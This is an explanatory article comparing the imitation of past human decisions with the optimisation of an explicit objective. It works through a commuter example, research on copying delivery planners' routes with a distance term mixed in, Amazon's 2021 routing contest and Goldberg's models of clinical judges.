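# Imitating past human decisions versus optimising the objective behind them

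## What it means to copy a choice rather than pursue its goal

A computer program can learn to make decisions by copying what people decided in the past, or by searching for whatever scores best on some measure of success. The two methods often lead to the same decision, but they can differ when the reason for a past decision no longer applies. For example, a commuter makes an eight-minute detour on the way to work every morning to drop off a child at school. An app stores the routes, and a model trained on them predicts each morning's drive correctly for a year. Then the school closes, and the child starts at another one within walking distance. The commuter takes the direct road from the first morning. The model still predicts the detour, and takes it if it steers the car, because every drive it learned from went past the school and the data didn't record why.

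The model is doing what it was trained to do, which is to match the commuter's past choices. Its training did not require it to represent the objective, meaning the purpose of those choices. An objective can have several parts (here, delivering the child and getting to work on time), and people rarely write all of them down.

### The terms

A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A commuter's policy might include "at the fork by the petrol station, on a weekday at eight, turn left with probability 0.95". The record is the set of stored past decisions that a model learns from, such as route plans, driving logs, chess moves or ratings. A demonstration is one recorded example of a person doing the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use the word only for examples that include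 both the situation and the action the person took in it. They would call a log of where the car went, without the driver's actions, an observation.

Imitation, or copying, means training a policy to give high probability to the actions people took. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the person's action in each recorded situation as the correct answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual first step of fine-tuning language models, training on answers written by experts, as a close relative of behaviour cloning, with the user's prompt as the situation and the expert's answer as the action.

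A reward is a number that says how good an outcome or an action is. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act and reinforcing the actions that earn more reward. The learner isn't shown the right action, so it has to try things. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward may arrive long after the decision that earned it, as in chess, where the result comes only at the end of the game. Somebody also has to supply the reward, and if the formula is badly chosen, the policy may exploit its gaps. Much of the appeal of imitation is that people can often show how to do a task more easily than they can write down what counts as doing it well.

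A preference model also learns from human choices, but it gives each option a score instead of picking an action. In the commonest version, the probability that a person chooses option A over option B is

exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)),

where r is the score. If a commuter takes the car rather than the bus on nine mornings out of ten, the model fits those choices by scoring the car about 2.2 points higher. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, so the scores have no natural zero and do not stand for minutes or money. The commuting example is close to the history: as Zeng and colleagues recount, researchers first used such models to describe how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose between ways of travelling in a city. Language-model developers now fit the same formula to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and call the resulting score a reward.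 The name can mislead. A high score means that people tend to choose the option, which may or may not mean that the option works.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed choices, which Ng and Russell assumed to be optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference from behaviour cloning with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that infers the reward might learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can then look for such roads anywhere. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) claims more generally that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a learned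 policy unusable, while the reward still applies. The right reward can be hard to identify, however, because many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

### The two training targets

Write s for a situation, a for an action and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation. Imitation looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(a|s), added up over every recorded pair of s and a.

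The logarithm is zero when the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and it drops without limit as the probability approaches 0. A policy therefore scores very badly if it rules out something a person did. Suppose the app stored 200 mornings, with the detour on 180 and the direct road on the 20 that fell in school holidays, and the model's only input is the time of day. If it gives the detour probability p, the sum is 180 log p + 20 log(1 − p). The sum is highest, at about −65, when p = 0.9, so the best copy takes the detour as often as the commuter did. A policy that chooses either road with equal probability scores about −139.

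Optimisation looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over everything that might happen when the policy itself chooses the actions. In the commuter example, each minute of driving subtracts one point, and delivering the child to an open school adds 30. The direct road takes 20 minutes and the detour 28. While the school is open, the detour scores 2 and the direct road −20, so the best policy takes the detour. Once the school closes, the scores are −28 and −20, and the best policy drives straight to work. It needs no examples of anyone making this switch, provided that it detects the closure. It does need the 30 points, because a reward that counted only minutes would favour the direct road every day,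 even when the child had to be taken to school.

The imitation sum contains only situations, actions and the policy's probabilities, so it does not measure whether an action worked. The last turn before a crash counts as much as the last turn before the office car park. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) gives a short derivation showing why consequences do not enter the sum, even though demonstrations often record them. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each situation that follows. The world's probabilities do not depend on the policy, so they do not affect which policy comes out best and can be dropped.

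Imitation adjusts the policy's parameters to make each recorded action more likely. The basic reinforcement-learning method in Gammelli and colleagues' textbook makes the same adjustment, but it takes the actions from the policy's own attempts and multiplies each adjustment by the attempt's total reward. Actions from successful attempts become much more likely, while those from poor attempts become only slightly more likely, or less likely. Imitation has no such multiplier, so it does not favour actions from drives that went well.

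The imitation sum is thus one kind of agreement score, which is any measure of how closely a model's output matches what people did. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error in robots does not guarantee success at the task, and cites a comparison across eight manipulation tasks that supports this. In the same comparison, policies trained on human demonstrations could solve some tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not, so including a reward in the formula does not guarantee success either.

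### When copying and optimising coincide

Imitating people's decisions and optimising their objective lead to the same behaviour, or at least to equally good behaviour, when four conditions all hold: people chose well, the model meets the situations in the record, it can do what people can do, and it fits the record exactly. If people took the best available action in every situation, and the model takes the same actions in the same situations with the same effects, it earns as much reward as any policy could. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

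"Chose well" has to mean well as measured by the reward that the optimiser would have maximised. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behaviour cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally, but real drivers do not act optimally. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns from a human driver how hard to accelerate behind another car, and the data include the driver's operating errors without marking them as errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, drop the assumption and let the expert be any policy, but their results then limit only how far the copy falls short of that expert, so a faithful copy of a mediocre planner still meets the limit. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that, with some exceptions, researchers do not design an imitation learner to outperform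 the person it copies.

The closed school breaks the condition about familiar situations. If every recorded morning had an open school, the imitation sum has no term for a closed one, and the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network extrapolates. However, if the model had access to the school calendar and the record included those 20 holiday mornings, the best copy would make the detour on school days and take the direct road on the others. It would very likely handle the closure too. Copying can follow a purpose it does not represent, as long as the record shows how people act both when the purpose applies and when it does not.

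A policy can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. One wrong turn puts the car on a street that the commuter never drove, where the next mistake is more likely. In the standard analysis that Foster and colleagues set out, the possible loss grows with the error rate multiplied by the number of decisions. At one error per thousand decisions, a journey of 200 decisions has up to a 20% chance of leaving the recorded path, and in the worst case the policy never recovers. Foster and colleagues proved that this pessimism comes partly from the analysis itself. When a policy trains on the logarithmic sum above and the total reward at stake stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations it needs does not have to grow with the length of the task.

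Ability matters because a good action for one body can be bad or impossible for another. Gammelli and colleagues mention robots that learn from human demonstrations but cannot execute some of the movements. If the commuter rides a motorcycle between lanes of stopped traffic, a model that drives a van cannot follow, and its best route may be a different road.

An exact fit depends on both the model and its training. Foster and colleagues assume for most of their results that the model can represent the expert's policy. When it can't, the copy may do something no person would do. *Physical AI* gives the example of people who pick up a cup either by the handle or by the rim. A model that can output only one grasp, and is trained to minimise its squared distance from the recorded ones, learns the average of the two and may close its gripper on neither the handle nor the rim. Even a model with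 enough capacity may miss the best fit, because training a large neural network does not reliably find it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions, fitting a language model's policy directly to human preferences produces the same policy as fitting a reward to those preferences and then running reinforcement learning on that reward. Both methods start from the same human judgements, and neither adds a separate measurement of whether the answers achieved anything, so the theorem leaves open whether the people who made those judgements chose well.

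People disagree mainly about how often the four conditions hold and which failures do the most damage when they don't. There are four main positions. Some would copy people, because they think human choices contain goals and constraints that nobody has managed to write down, which makes a close copy the best available guide. Others would optimise a stated objective, because they think the outcome is what matters, and would have a program aim at it directly even if that means departing from what people did. A third group would treat past choices as evidence of what people want, infer the objective from them, and have a program pursue it, perhaps better than people could. A fourth group would combine imitation with optimisation. They keep imitation as the base and add an objective term, which measures the goal directly, such as the kilometres driven in a study of delivery routes. A mixing weight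 sets how much each part counts.

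## A delivery company whose route planners were copied by a model

Rocsildes Canoy and Tias Guns, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, worked with a small transport company whose planners decided each day which vehicle would serve which customers, and in what order. In *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions* (2019), they fitted a model to the planners' finished plans and used it to propose new ones, hoping that the planners would have less to correct. They also tried adding a term for distance, but the model did best without it. Two years later, with Víctor Bucarey and Jayanta Mandi, they reworked that term and recommended using it, because a model built only from past plans does not account for how far the vehicles drive.

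### Why planners override the shortest plan

The vehicle routing problem is to find the cheapest set of routes that serves a list of customers from one depot. Dantzig and Ramser first put it into mathematical form in 1959, for a fleet of petrol trucks. In the version that Canoy and Guns used, exactly one vehicle visits each customer, every vehicle starts and ends at the depot, and no vehicle carries more than its capacity. Write c_ij for the cost of driving from stop i to stop j, and let x_ij be 1 if some vehicle drives that leg and 0 if none does. Ordinary route software, called a solver, then looks for the valid plan with the smallest

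Σ c_ij x_ij, added up over all pairs of stops.

The quantity to minimise is usually distance or travel time. The problem is hard because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of customers. A single vehicle could visit 35 customers in about 10^40 different orders.

Canoy and Guns observed that planners heavily modify the plans that such software produces, or edit an old plan that worked before. *Learn-n-Route* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2021) mentions reasons such as good places for lunch breaks, customers who are better served early or late, and drivers who are more willing than others to take extra stops. Canoy, Bucarey and Guns add that drivers know certain neighbourhoods and the state of the roads. A company may also want to share the work fairly among its drivers. Planners could in principle express all this as constraints and penalties, but they find it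 much easier to fix the plan.

*Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) describes planners of Canadian log trucks who still adjust optimised plans by hand, because the software has a fixed set of rules while the rules of the job change, sometimes with the season. Few planners have the mathematical training to update the software. But the paper also notes that they make these adjustments under time pressure and to one part of the plan at a time, without seeing the effect on the whole, so an adjustment can add needless driving.

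A stored plan can therefore contain both useful knowledge and waste, with no labels to tell them apart. Reusing old plans makes this worse. If a planner made one awkward choice in the spring and kept editing the same plan until the autumn, the record contains that choice dozens of times, though the planner may have thought about it only once.

### Counting which stop follows which

The model is simple enough to build by hand. For every pair of stops, a program counts how many stored plans send a vehicle straight from i to j. Call this count f_ij. Dividing it by the number of times any vehicle left i gives a probability:

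p_ij = f_ij / Σ_k f_ik.

If vehicles left stop A on ten days, going to B on eight and to C on two, then the probability of going from A to B is 0.8 and from A to C is 0.2. The grid of all these probabilities is the transition matrix. It is a policy, with the current stop as the situation and the next stop as the action. Setting the probabilities to the observed shares maximises the imitation sum for a policy whose only input is the current stop, just as the best copy of the commuter took the detour on nine mornings out of ten.

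Looking only at the current stop is a drastic simplification, as the researchers acknowledged, because planners also consider where a vehicle has been and where it still has to go. In 2021 the group tried a model that used the last two stops. It was better at deciding which customers belonged on the same route, but hardly any better at predicting the individual legs, and its fastest version needed more than 2,000 seconds to plan one day. With 73 stops, a one-stop model has about 5,000 probabilities and a two-stop model has about 390,000, which is a lot to estimate from nine months of plans.

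Two adjustments deal with the shortage of data. Smoothing adds a small number λ to every count, so that a leg nobody has driven gets a low probability instead of zero:

p_ij = (f_ij + λ) / Σ_k (f_ik + λ).

Without smoothing, a single new leg would give a whole plan a probability of zero. With 73 stops and λ = 1, the ten departures from A would give B a probability of 9/83 (about 0.11), C 3/83 (about 0.04), and every other stop 1/83. These are far from the unsmoothed 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C, but B still ranks first and C second, which may be why smoothing made very little difference to the results.

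The weighting of past plans mattered more. The researchers compared equal weights, weights that rise with time, and weights that depend on how many stops a past day shares with the present one. The most accurate scheme was exponential weighting, which they introduced in 2021. At its default setting, each plan counts 0.3 times as much as the plan that followed it. Because they sorted the plans by weekday, the latest plan for the same weekday had about 70% of the total weight and the one before it 21%. The most accurate model therefore largely repeated the previous week's plan, which fits the observation that planners reuse old plans.

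### Optimising for resemblance

The transition matrix gives probabilities for single legs, but a day's work needs a complete plan. Canoy and Guns treated a plan's probability as the product of its legs' probabilities, and looked for the valid plan with the highest product. Route solvers instead minimise a sum over the legs. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so if each leg has the value −log p_ij, the plan with the lowest total is the plan with the highest probability.

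For example, suppose two plans differ in only two legs, which have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in the first plan and 0.8 and 0.2 in the second. The products are 0.25 and 0.16. The negative natural logs of the probabilities add up to 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 for the first plan and 0.22 + 1.61 = 1.83 for the second. The solver minimises this sum, so it picks the plan with two fairly common legs over the plan with one very common leg and one rare one.

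A company can therefore keep its existing solver and replace the table of distances with a table of −log p. The new table also makes the solver faster. In the 2019 tests, it found the best plan in a tenth of a second on average, whereas with distances it often reached its ten-minute limit before proving it had found the shortest plan. Canoy and Guns noticed that most of the learned probabilities were close to zero, which leaves the solver far fewer options worth considering.

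The solver optimises as thoroughly as it would if it were minimising kilometres, but it finds the plan made up of the legs that planners used most. It gives equal weight to a leg that planners chose because it avoids a blocked street and a leg that they kept out of habit, if the two occur equally often.

Copying of this kind can still pick up information that nobody gave the program. Canoy and Guns ran the solver without data on order sizes or vehicle capacities, and its plans were still closer to the planners' than those of a solver that minimised distance. The planners had respected the capacity of their vehicles, so their habits reflected it. Adding the real loads improved the match slightly and made it more consistent.

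### Adding the distance term

Canoy and Guns had already tried mixing in distance in 2019 to fill gaps in the record. When a new customer appears, smoothing gives every possible next stop the same probability, however far away it is. Planners who lack other information go by distance, so the researchers wanted the model to do the same.

By 2021, Canoy and colleagues had a different reason. They warned that using only the learned probabilities could lead to "purely mimicking the human behaviour", without any reasoning about the kilometres driven. They now treated distance as a separate objective, which the planners also cared about but the model had no way to optimise.

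Their correction turns distances into probabilities, so that they can be averaged with the learned ones. If d_ij is the distance from i to j, the distance-based probability is

q_ij = e^(−d_ij) / Σ_k e^(−d_ik).

This function is called a softmax. It gives near stops high probabilities and far stops low ones, and the probabilities for leaving any one stop add up to 1. The mixture is then

β p_ij + (1 − β) q_ij,

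and the solver receives −log of this number as the cost of the leg. The mixing weight β runs from 0 to 1. At β = 1 the solver uses only the record, and at β = 0 it uses only distance.

The softmax is a good choice because at β = 0 it gives back the ordinary routing problem exactly. Taking −log of q_ij produces two parts:

−log q_ij = d_ij + log Σ_k e^(−d_ik).

The first part is the length of the leg. The second part depends on the stop the vehicle is leaving, but not on where it goes next. In every valid plan, a vehicle leaves each customer exactly once, so the customers' second parts add the same amount to the total in every plan. The depot's contribution is also the same in every plan if the number of vehicles is fixed, as it was each day at this company. The solver therefore only has to minimise the sum of the d_ij, which is the total distance.

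The 2019 formula did not have this property. It made the probability of a leg proportional to 1/d_ij, and then

−log q_ij = log d_ij + log Σ_k (1/d_ik).

The second part again makes no difference, but the first is now the logarithm of the distance. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the solver in effect minimises the product of the distances, and a very short leg can offset a very long one. Suppose one plan has legs of 1 km and 9 km where another has two legs of 4 km. The second plan is shorter, at 8 km against 10 km, but the 2019 formula ranks the first plan higher because its product is 9 rather than 16.

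When Canoy and Guns used the distance-based probabilities alone, the resulting plans matched the planners' less closely than plans from a solver using ordinary distances. They thought this was because each probability is relative to the current stop, so the model can't compare legs that start in different places. The derivation suggests that the logarithm is the cause instead, since the softmax probabilities are also relative to the current stop and still recover the total distance.

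### A worked example

At stop A, the record gives B a probability of 0.8 and C 0.2. If B is 3 km away, C is 1 km away, and we ignore all other stops, the softmax gives B a probability of e^(−3) / (e^(−3) + e^(−1)), or about 0.12, and C 0.88. With β = 0.2, the mixture gives B a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.26, and C 0.74. The mixture therefore favours C by nearly three to one, although the copied policy favours B by four to one. The mixture favours B only when β is above about 0.56.

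The result also depends on the unit of distance. If the same distances are in metres, the exponentials in the softmax become e^(−3000) and e^(−1000), and B's share of the distance term drops to practically zero. In units of ten kilometres, the distances are 0.3 and 0.1, so the softmax gives them similar shares and B ranks first again.

| | B (3 km away) | C (1 km away) |
|---|---|---|
| Record only (β = 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
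| Distance only (β = 0), in kilometres | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Mixture at β = 0.2, in kilometres | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Mixture at β = 0.2, in metres | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Mixture at β = 0.2, in units of ten kilometres | 0.52 | 0.48 |

At β = 0 the unit is harmless: it multiplies the length of every plan by the same factor, and the shortest plan stays the shortest. At β = 1 distance plays no part. In between, the unit works as a second, hidden mixing weight. A β of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that distance has 80% of the influence, and a value that suits one company's data can't be carried over to another's unless the distances have the same scale. (The 2019 formula was immune to this, since 3 km is three times 1 km in any unit.)

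Averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm also limits the effect of distance. However far away B is, its mixed probability can't fall below 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the penalty for going there can't rise above 1.83. At 3 km the penalty is already 1.37, and moving B from 30 km away to 300 km away would add practically nothing. The distance term can therefore steer the solver away from a mildly wasteful habit, but the penalty it can put on a familiar leg is limited, and the limit is lowest for the legs that planners used most.

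In a real plan the solver chooses the legs together, because some vehicle has to visit B at some point, and going to C first may force a long drive later. The mixture changes the value assigned to each leg, and the solver then looks for the complete plan with the lowest total.

### The company's data

The company supplied 201 daily plans from a period of nine months, about 29 for each day of the week. The plans covered 73 different stops. Fourteen of these appeared in more than 195 plans, while 30 appeared in ten or fewer, which left little data on those customers.

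The company's work shrank partway through, from an average of 35 stops and nine vehicles a day to about 25 stops and six vehicles in the last 73 plans. Predictions became sharply worse on the first day after the drop, and for most weighting schemes the grouping of customers into routes stayed poor for another two or three plans. Exponential weighting recovered at once because it gave the older plans almost no weight. The researchers also reversed the data to simulate a sudden rise in customers, and the models adjusted faster to the rise than to the drop. In both cases the models recovered only because the planners had made new plans for the new situation, which the models could then copy.

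For the main tests, the group began with 152 plans for training and kept the last 49, all from after the drop, for testing. After each test day, the program added that day's real plan to the training data, as it would in daily use.

The group used two scores to compare the model's plans with the planners'. Route difference is the percentage of stops the model assigned to the wrong route. Arc difference is the percentage of legs in the planners' plan that are missing from the model's. Both scores are zero for a perfect copy. They also estimate how much a planner would have to change by hand to turn the model's plan into the real one.

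### What the distance term changed

The four researchers posted their first results in January 2021 and published revised figures in 2023. The figures for the planners' own plans and the distance solver's plans stayed the same, but the model's figures changed. All distances are daily averages for the whole fleet.

| Plan | 2021: km | 2021: route difference | 2021: arc difference | 2023: km | 2023: route difference | 2023: arc difference |
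|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance solver | 395.42 | 43.70% | 73.81% | 395.42 | 43.70% | 73.81% |
| Mixture, β = 0.2 | 412.86 | 19.68% | 22.46% | 400.31 | 34.39% | 42.77% |
| Mixture, β = 0.5 | 416.34 | 16.90% | 20.15% | 403.80 | 29.80% | 36.31% |
| Mixture, β = 0.8 | 418.94 | 16.85% | 19.75% | 414.46 | 22.86% | 25.57% |
| Pure imitation, β = 1 | 421.01 | 17.02% | 19.51% | 427.41 | 19.01% | 21.52% |
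| Planners | 412.13 | 0% | 0% | 412.13 | 0% | 0% |

The planners' routes were about 4% longer than the distance solver's. Presumably some of that extra driving bought the things that planners care about, such as sensible breaks and convenient delivery times. (The solver was allowed to stop within 5% of the optimum, so the truly shortest plans may be a little shorter still.)

Pure imitation added still more distance, even though the planners it copied paid attention to distance. The model's plans were 8.9 km (2.2%) longer than the planners' in the 2021 figures and 15.3 km (3.7%) longer in the 2023 figures.

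The likely reason is that when the usual next stop isn't on today's list, or a customer is new, a planner looks at the map, while the transition matrix has only smoothed counts, which don't distinguish short legs from long ones. One day that the researchers examined closely, with 24 stops and three vehicles, fits this explanation. Adding the distance term removed some long connections from the purely learned plan and shortened it from 352.71 km to 346.02 km, compared with 353.32 km for the planners' own plan. The arc difference also fell, from about 70% to 26%, so the distance term made the plan more like the planners' as well as shorter. This is only one day, however, and the 2021 and 2023 versions report identical results for this plan but different values of β (0.2 and 0.8 respectively).

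Averaged over all test days, shorter plans differed somewhat more from the planners' own. In the 2021 figures, moving from pure imitation to β = 0.2 cut 8.15 km a day and brought the total distance to within a kilometre of the planners'. Route difference rose by 2.7 percentage points and arc difference by 3. On a day with 25 stops and six vehicles, that is less than one more stop on the wrong route and about one more leg to correct. Canoy and colleagues recommended β = 0.2 on this basis.

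In the revised figures, β = 0.2 saves far more distance, bringing the total 12 km below the planners', but more than 40% of the planners' legs are missing. The weight that comes closest to the planners' mileage is now 0.8, which became the new recommendation. The researchers gave no reason for the change. A different scale for the distances could explain why the same β now gives distance more influence, but it can't explain everything, because the figures for pure imitation, which doesn't use distances, changed too.

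In both versions, a model that only imitates the planners produces longer routes than they do, and giving suitable weight to distance removes the excess while only modestly reducing agreement with them. The value of β that achieves this differs between the versions, so neither 0.2 nor 0.8 should be quoted as the right balance between imitating the planners and reducing distance.

### Why the agreement scores missed it

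In 2019 Canoy and Guns compared values of β only by how closely the model's routes agreed with the planners' routes, and the model did best when it used the record of past routes and ignored distance. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that the distance term was useless.

An agreement score treats the planners' plan as the correct answer, so any departure counts as an error, even one that saves fuel and inconveniences nobody. In an extreme case, reversing a route makes every leg count as wrong, although the vehicle serves the same customers and, if the roads are equally good in both directions, covers the same distance. A copied plan that is 9 km too long loses no points for the extra distance itself.

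The 2021 table has the same bias. Arc difference is lowest for pure imitation, at 19.51%, though a β of 0.7 comes within 0.02 points of it. Route difference is lowest at β = 0.9. In the 2023 figures, pure imitation does best on both scores. Someone who chose a model by these scores would pick pure imitation or something close to it, even though pure imitation produces the longest routes. Canoy and colleagues warned that the scores "tell only one side of the story", a problem they saw only because they put the kilometres next to the agreement scores.

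Dismissing agreement would also be a mistake. A planner who has to rearrange half of the plan every morning will stop using the software, and the distance solver's plans would need that much rearranging because they leave out nearly three quarters of the planners' legs. Agreement is also the only measure in the study that reflects lunch breaks, parking and other things nobody wrote down.

### One company and one measured goal

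These results come from 49 test days at one small company. The published distances are averages without error ranges, and a difference of 9 km in 412 could shift with a different set of days. The researchers called for tests on other data, since other companies' routes may be more or less regular. They also ran experiments on artificial routes, in which the counting method did about as well as inverse optimisation and took less computing time. Those experiments don't replace tests on other companies' data, because the "experts" were solvers given slightly altered distances rather than human planners.

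Distance was also the only goal that anyone measured. The mixture at β = 0.2 in the 2021 figures matched the planners' mileage and kept more than three quarters of their legs, but neither the kilometres nor the agreement scores show whether it kept the legs that mattered. The mixture was at least as good as the planners' plan if the legs it dropped were mostly old habits, but worse if they were the ones that got a driver to a customer before closing time. Finding out would have required a trial in which drivers followed the model's plans and somebody recorded late deliveries, overtime and complaints.

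The researchers also chose the mixing weight β by hand, picking the value at which the model's routes were about as long as the planners'. This assumes that the planners drove the right distance, which is a sensible default when nobody knows what their extra 17 km over the distance solver's routes were for. But choosing β this way still imitates the planners, so a company that wanted to cut its fuel bill would need another rule.

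Learning the weight from data doesn't get around this. Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2022), in *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences*, argued that nobody can know the best mixture in advance. Using 6,112 Amazon delivery routes, their program started with equal weights for distance and history, had a solver plan a tour of the delivery zones, and adjusted the weights whenever the tour differed from the recorded one. After one pass through the data, the weight on distance had risen to 1.58 and the weight on history to 2.33, and further passes increased the relative weight on history. Because the program adjusted the weights to match past routes, they are the ones that best reproduce what people did, and they might be quite wrong for a company that wants to improve on those routes.

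Adding distance helped on the Amazon data, although it had brought no improvement at the small company in 2019. An equal mixture of distance and history matched the recorded order of zones better than history alone, with an average error score of 0.0291 against 0.0374. The Amazon record was spread over 8,868 zones, so there must have been many more gaps in the history for distance to fill. Learning the weights instead of setting them equal lowered the error only to 0.0289.

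Experts had also graded each Amazon route as high, medium or low in quality, so the researchers tried training the model on only the high-quality routes. Its predictions got worse, with a score of 0.0317. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training data, since less than half of the routes had the top grade. However, the test routes included all three grades, so a model trained on only the best routes would also have scored worse for failing to predict the lower-graded ones.

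In later work, the researcher still has to set the balance, β. In 2025, Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Preference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Historical Route Estimation*, trained a neural network with a reward that subtracts (1 − β) times the distance and β times the arc difference. The Brussels group's alternative, proposed with its revised figures in 2023, was to compute several plans with different values of β and let the planner pick one each day.

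## The case for copying people

The planners' routes at the small transport company were about 17 km a day longer than the distance solver's, and nobody recorded why. People who favour copying see this as a reason to be wary of the solver, because a program that minimises only distance will save the 17 km but lose whatever the planners gained from the extra driving. A program that copies the planners might keep that benefit, even if nobody can say what it is.

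The second argument for copying is that a copy can make better decisions than the person it copies. People are inconsistent, and a model that learns what they usually do can leave out some of their slips.

### Amazon's contest to predict its drivers

Amazon's software computes a delivery route for each driver, but drivers often depart from it. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together, and routing models leave these things out. To get this knowledge into the models, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge in 2021. They asked for routes as similar as possible to those of experienced drivers and gave no points for making a route shorter.

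*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the 6,112 routes that entrants received and the Brussels group later used. Amazon drivers had driven them in 2018 in and around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. The data for each route included the order in which the driver visited the stops, the estimated travel time between every pair of stops, the size of each package, any promised delivery window, and a code for the planning zone of each stop. The average route had 148 stops and took about eight hours. The organisers tested the entries on 3,072 other routes.

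The routes' quality grades reflected driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity, and all the test routes had the top grade. The contest therefore supports copying more strongly than it would have with a plain log of routes. Amazon didn't give entrants a formula for a convenient, efficient and safe route, but it could judge routes after they were driven and pick good ones as the standard.

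Van Beek (2022), in *Learning Drivers' Preferences in Delivery Route Planning*, gives the formula for the score:

score = SD × ERP_norm / ERP_e.

SD, the sequence deviation, compares the positions of the stops in the two routes. ERP_e is the number of edits that turn one sequence into the other, and ERP_norm is the total penalty for those edits, measured in normalised travel time. A perfect match scores zero. Dividing ERP_norm by ERP_e gives the average penalty per edit, so confusing two neighbouring houses raises the score much less than confusing two suburbs.

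*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) describes the entry that won the $100,000 first prize, a route solver that minimised travel time while following rules taken from past routes. The team started with the shortest route and compared it with the drivers' routes. The most obvious difference was that drivers finished one zone before going to the next, so the team made this a rule.

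The next rule set the order of the zones in each new route. The program found the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with the new one, giving extra weight to routes with better grades, and visited the shared zones in the same order. Combining several past routes worked no better than using one. Cook and colleagues also noticed patterns in the zone codes. One driver visited zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, and the program learned to follow such patterns.

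The table shows how closely each version matched 1,107 of the high-quality routes that Amazon had released, using an improved version of the program.

| Route | Score (lower is closer to the driver's) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| Shortest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with zone order from the most similar past route | 0.032 |
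| The same, with patterns in the zone codes | 0.020 |
| Shortest route that follows the driver's real zone order | 0.005 |

The last row is a benchmark, since nobody knows the driver's zone order in advance. It shows that nearly all the difference between the drivers and the solver lay in the order of the zones. Within a zone, minimising travel time gave routes close enough to the drivers' own. The winning entry in the contest scored 0.0248. The runners-up, three MIT students, scored 0.0353 with a similar division of the problem, described in *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023). They ordered the zones, then the stops within each zone, and reversed some sequences because drivers tended to visit stops with many packages early.

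On the same 1,107 routes, the drivers' sequences took 12.9% more travel time than the shortest ones, or about 23 minutes a day. Merchán and colleagues put the average day at 3.6 hours of driving and 4.5 hours of serving customers. The extra travel time comes to about nine and a half seconds per stop. If the drivers' order saved them that much time at each stop, perhaps because they found parcels faster or parked once for several houses, it made up for the extra driving. A solver that minimises only travel time would remove the 23 minutes but might lengthen the working day.

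The contest doesn't establish that this happened. Cook and colleagues point out that the drivers started from routes that Amazon had computed but did not release. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of a recorded sequence came from the driver and how much from the software, and a regular sweep through zones that Amazon itself had drawn could easily have come from the software. The program also could learn little about individual streets from the record, because few stops or streets appeared more than once. Learning where to park, which was one of Amazon's reasons for holding the contest, would require a record with many visits to the same places.

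*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) also objects that the contest ignored a route's total cost, one of the industry's main objectives. Late deliveries illustrate the problem. By the estimated times in the data, the drivers' own sequences missed 647 of the delivery windows Amazon had promised its customers. When Cook and colleagues added a penalty for lateness to their full set of rules, their program's score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215, so an entrant did better in the contest by ignoring those windows.

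### Models that beat the judges they copied

Amazon could grade its routes afterwards, but often nobody can tell how good a decision was. A psychologist at a suicide prevention centre has to judge how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what happened. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether anything could improve such judgements without information about outcomes, and proposed copying the psychologist.

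A researcher collects the psychologist's ratings of many callers, along with the cues behind them, such as past attempts or access to a weapon, and finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the ratings. This sum is a model of the psychologist. It is fitted without data on who later attempted suicide, but it is more consistent than the psychologist. It always gives the same cues the same rating, while the psychologist gets tired, bored and distracted and may rate the same caller differently on different days.

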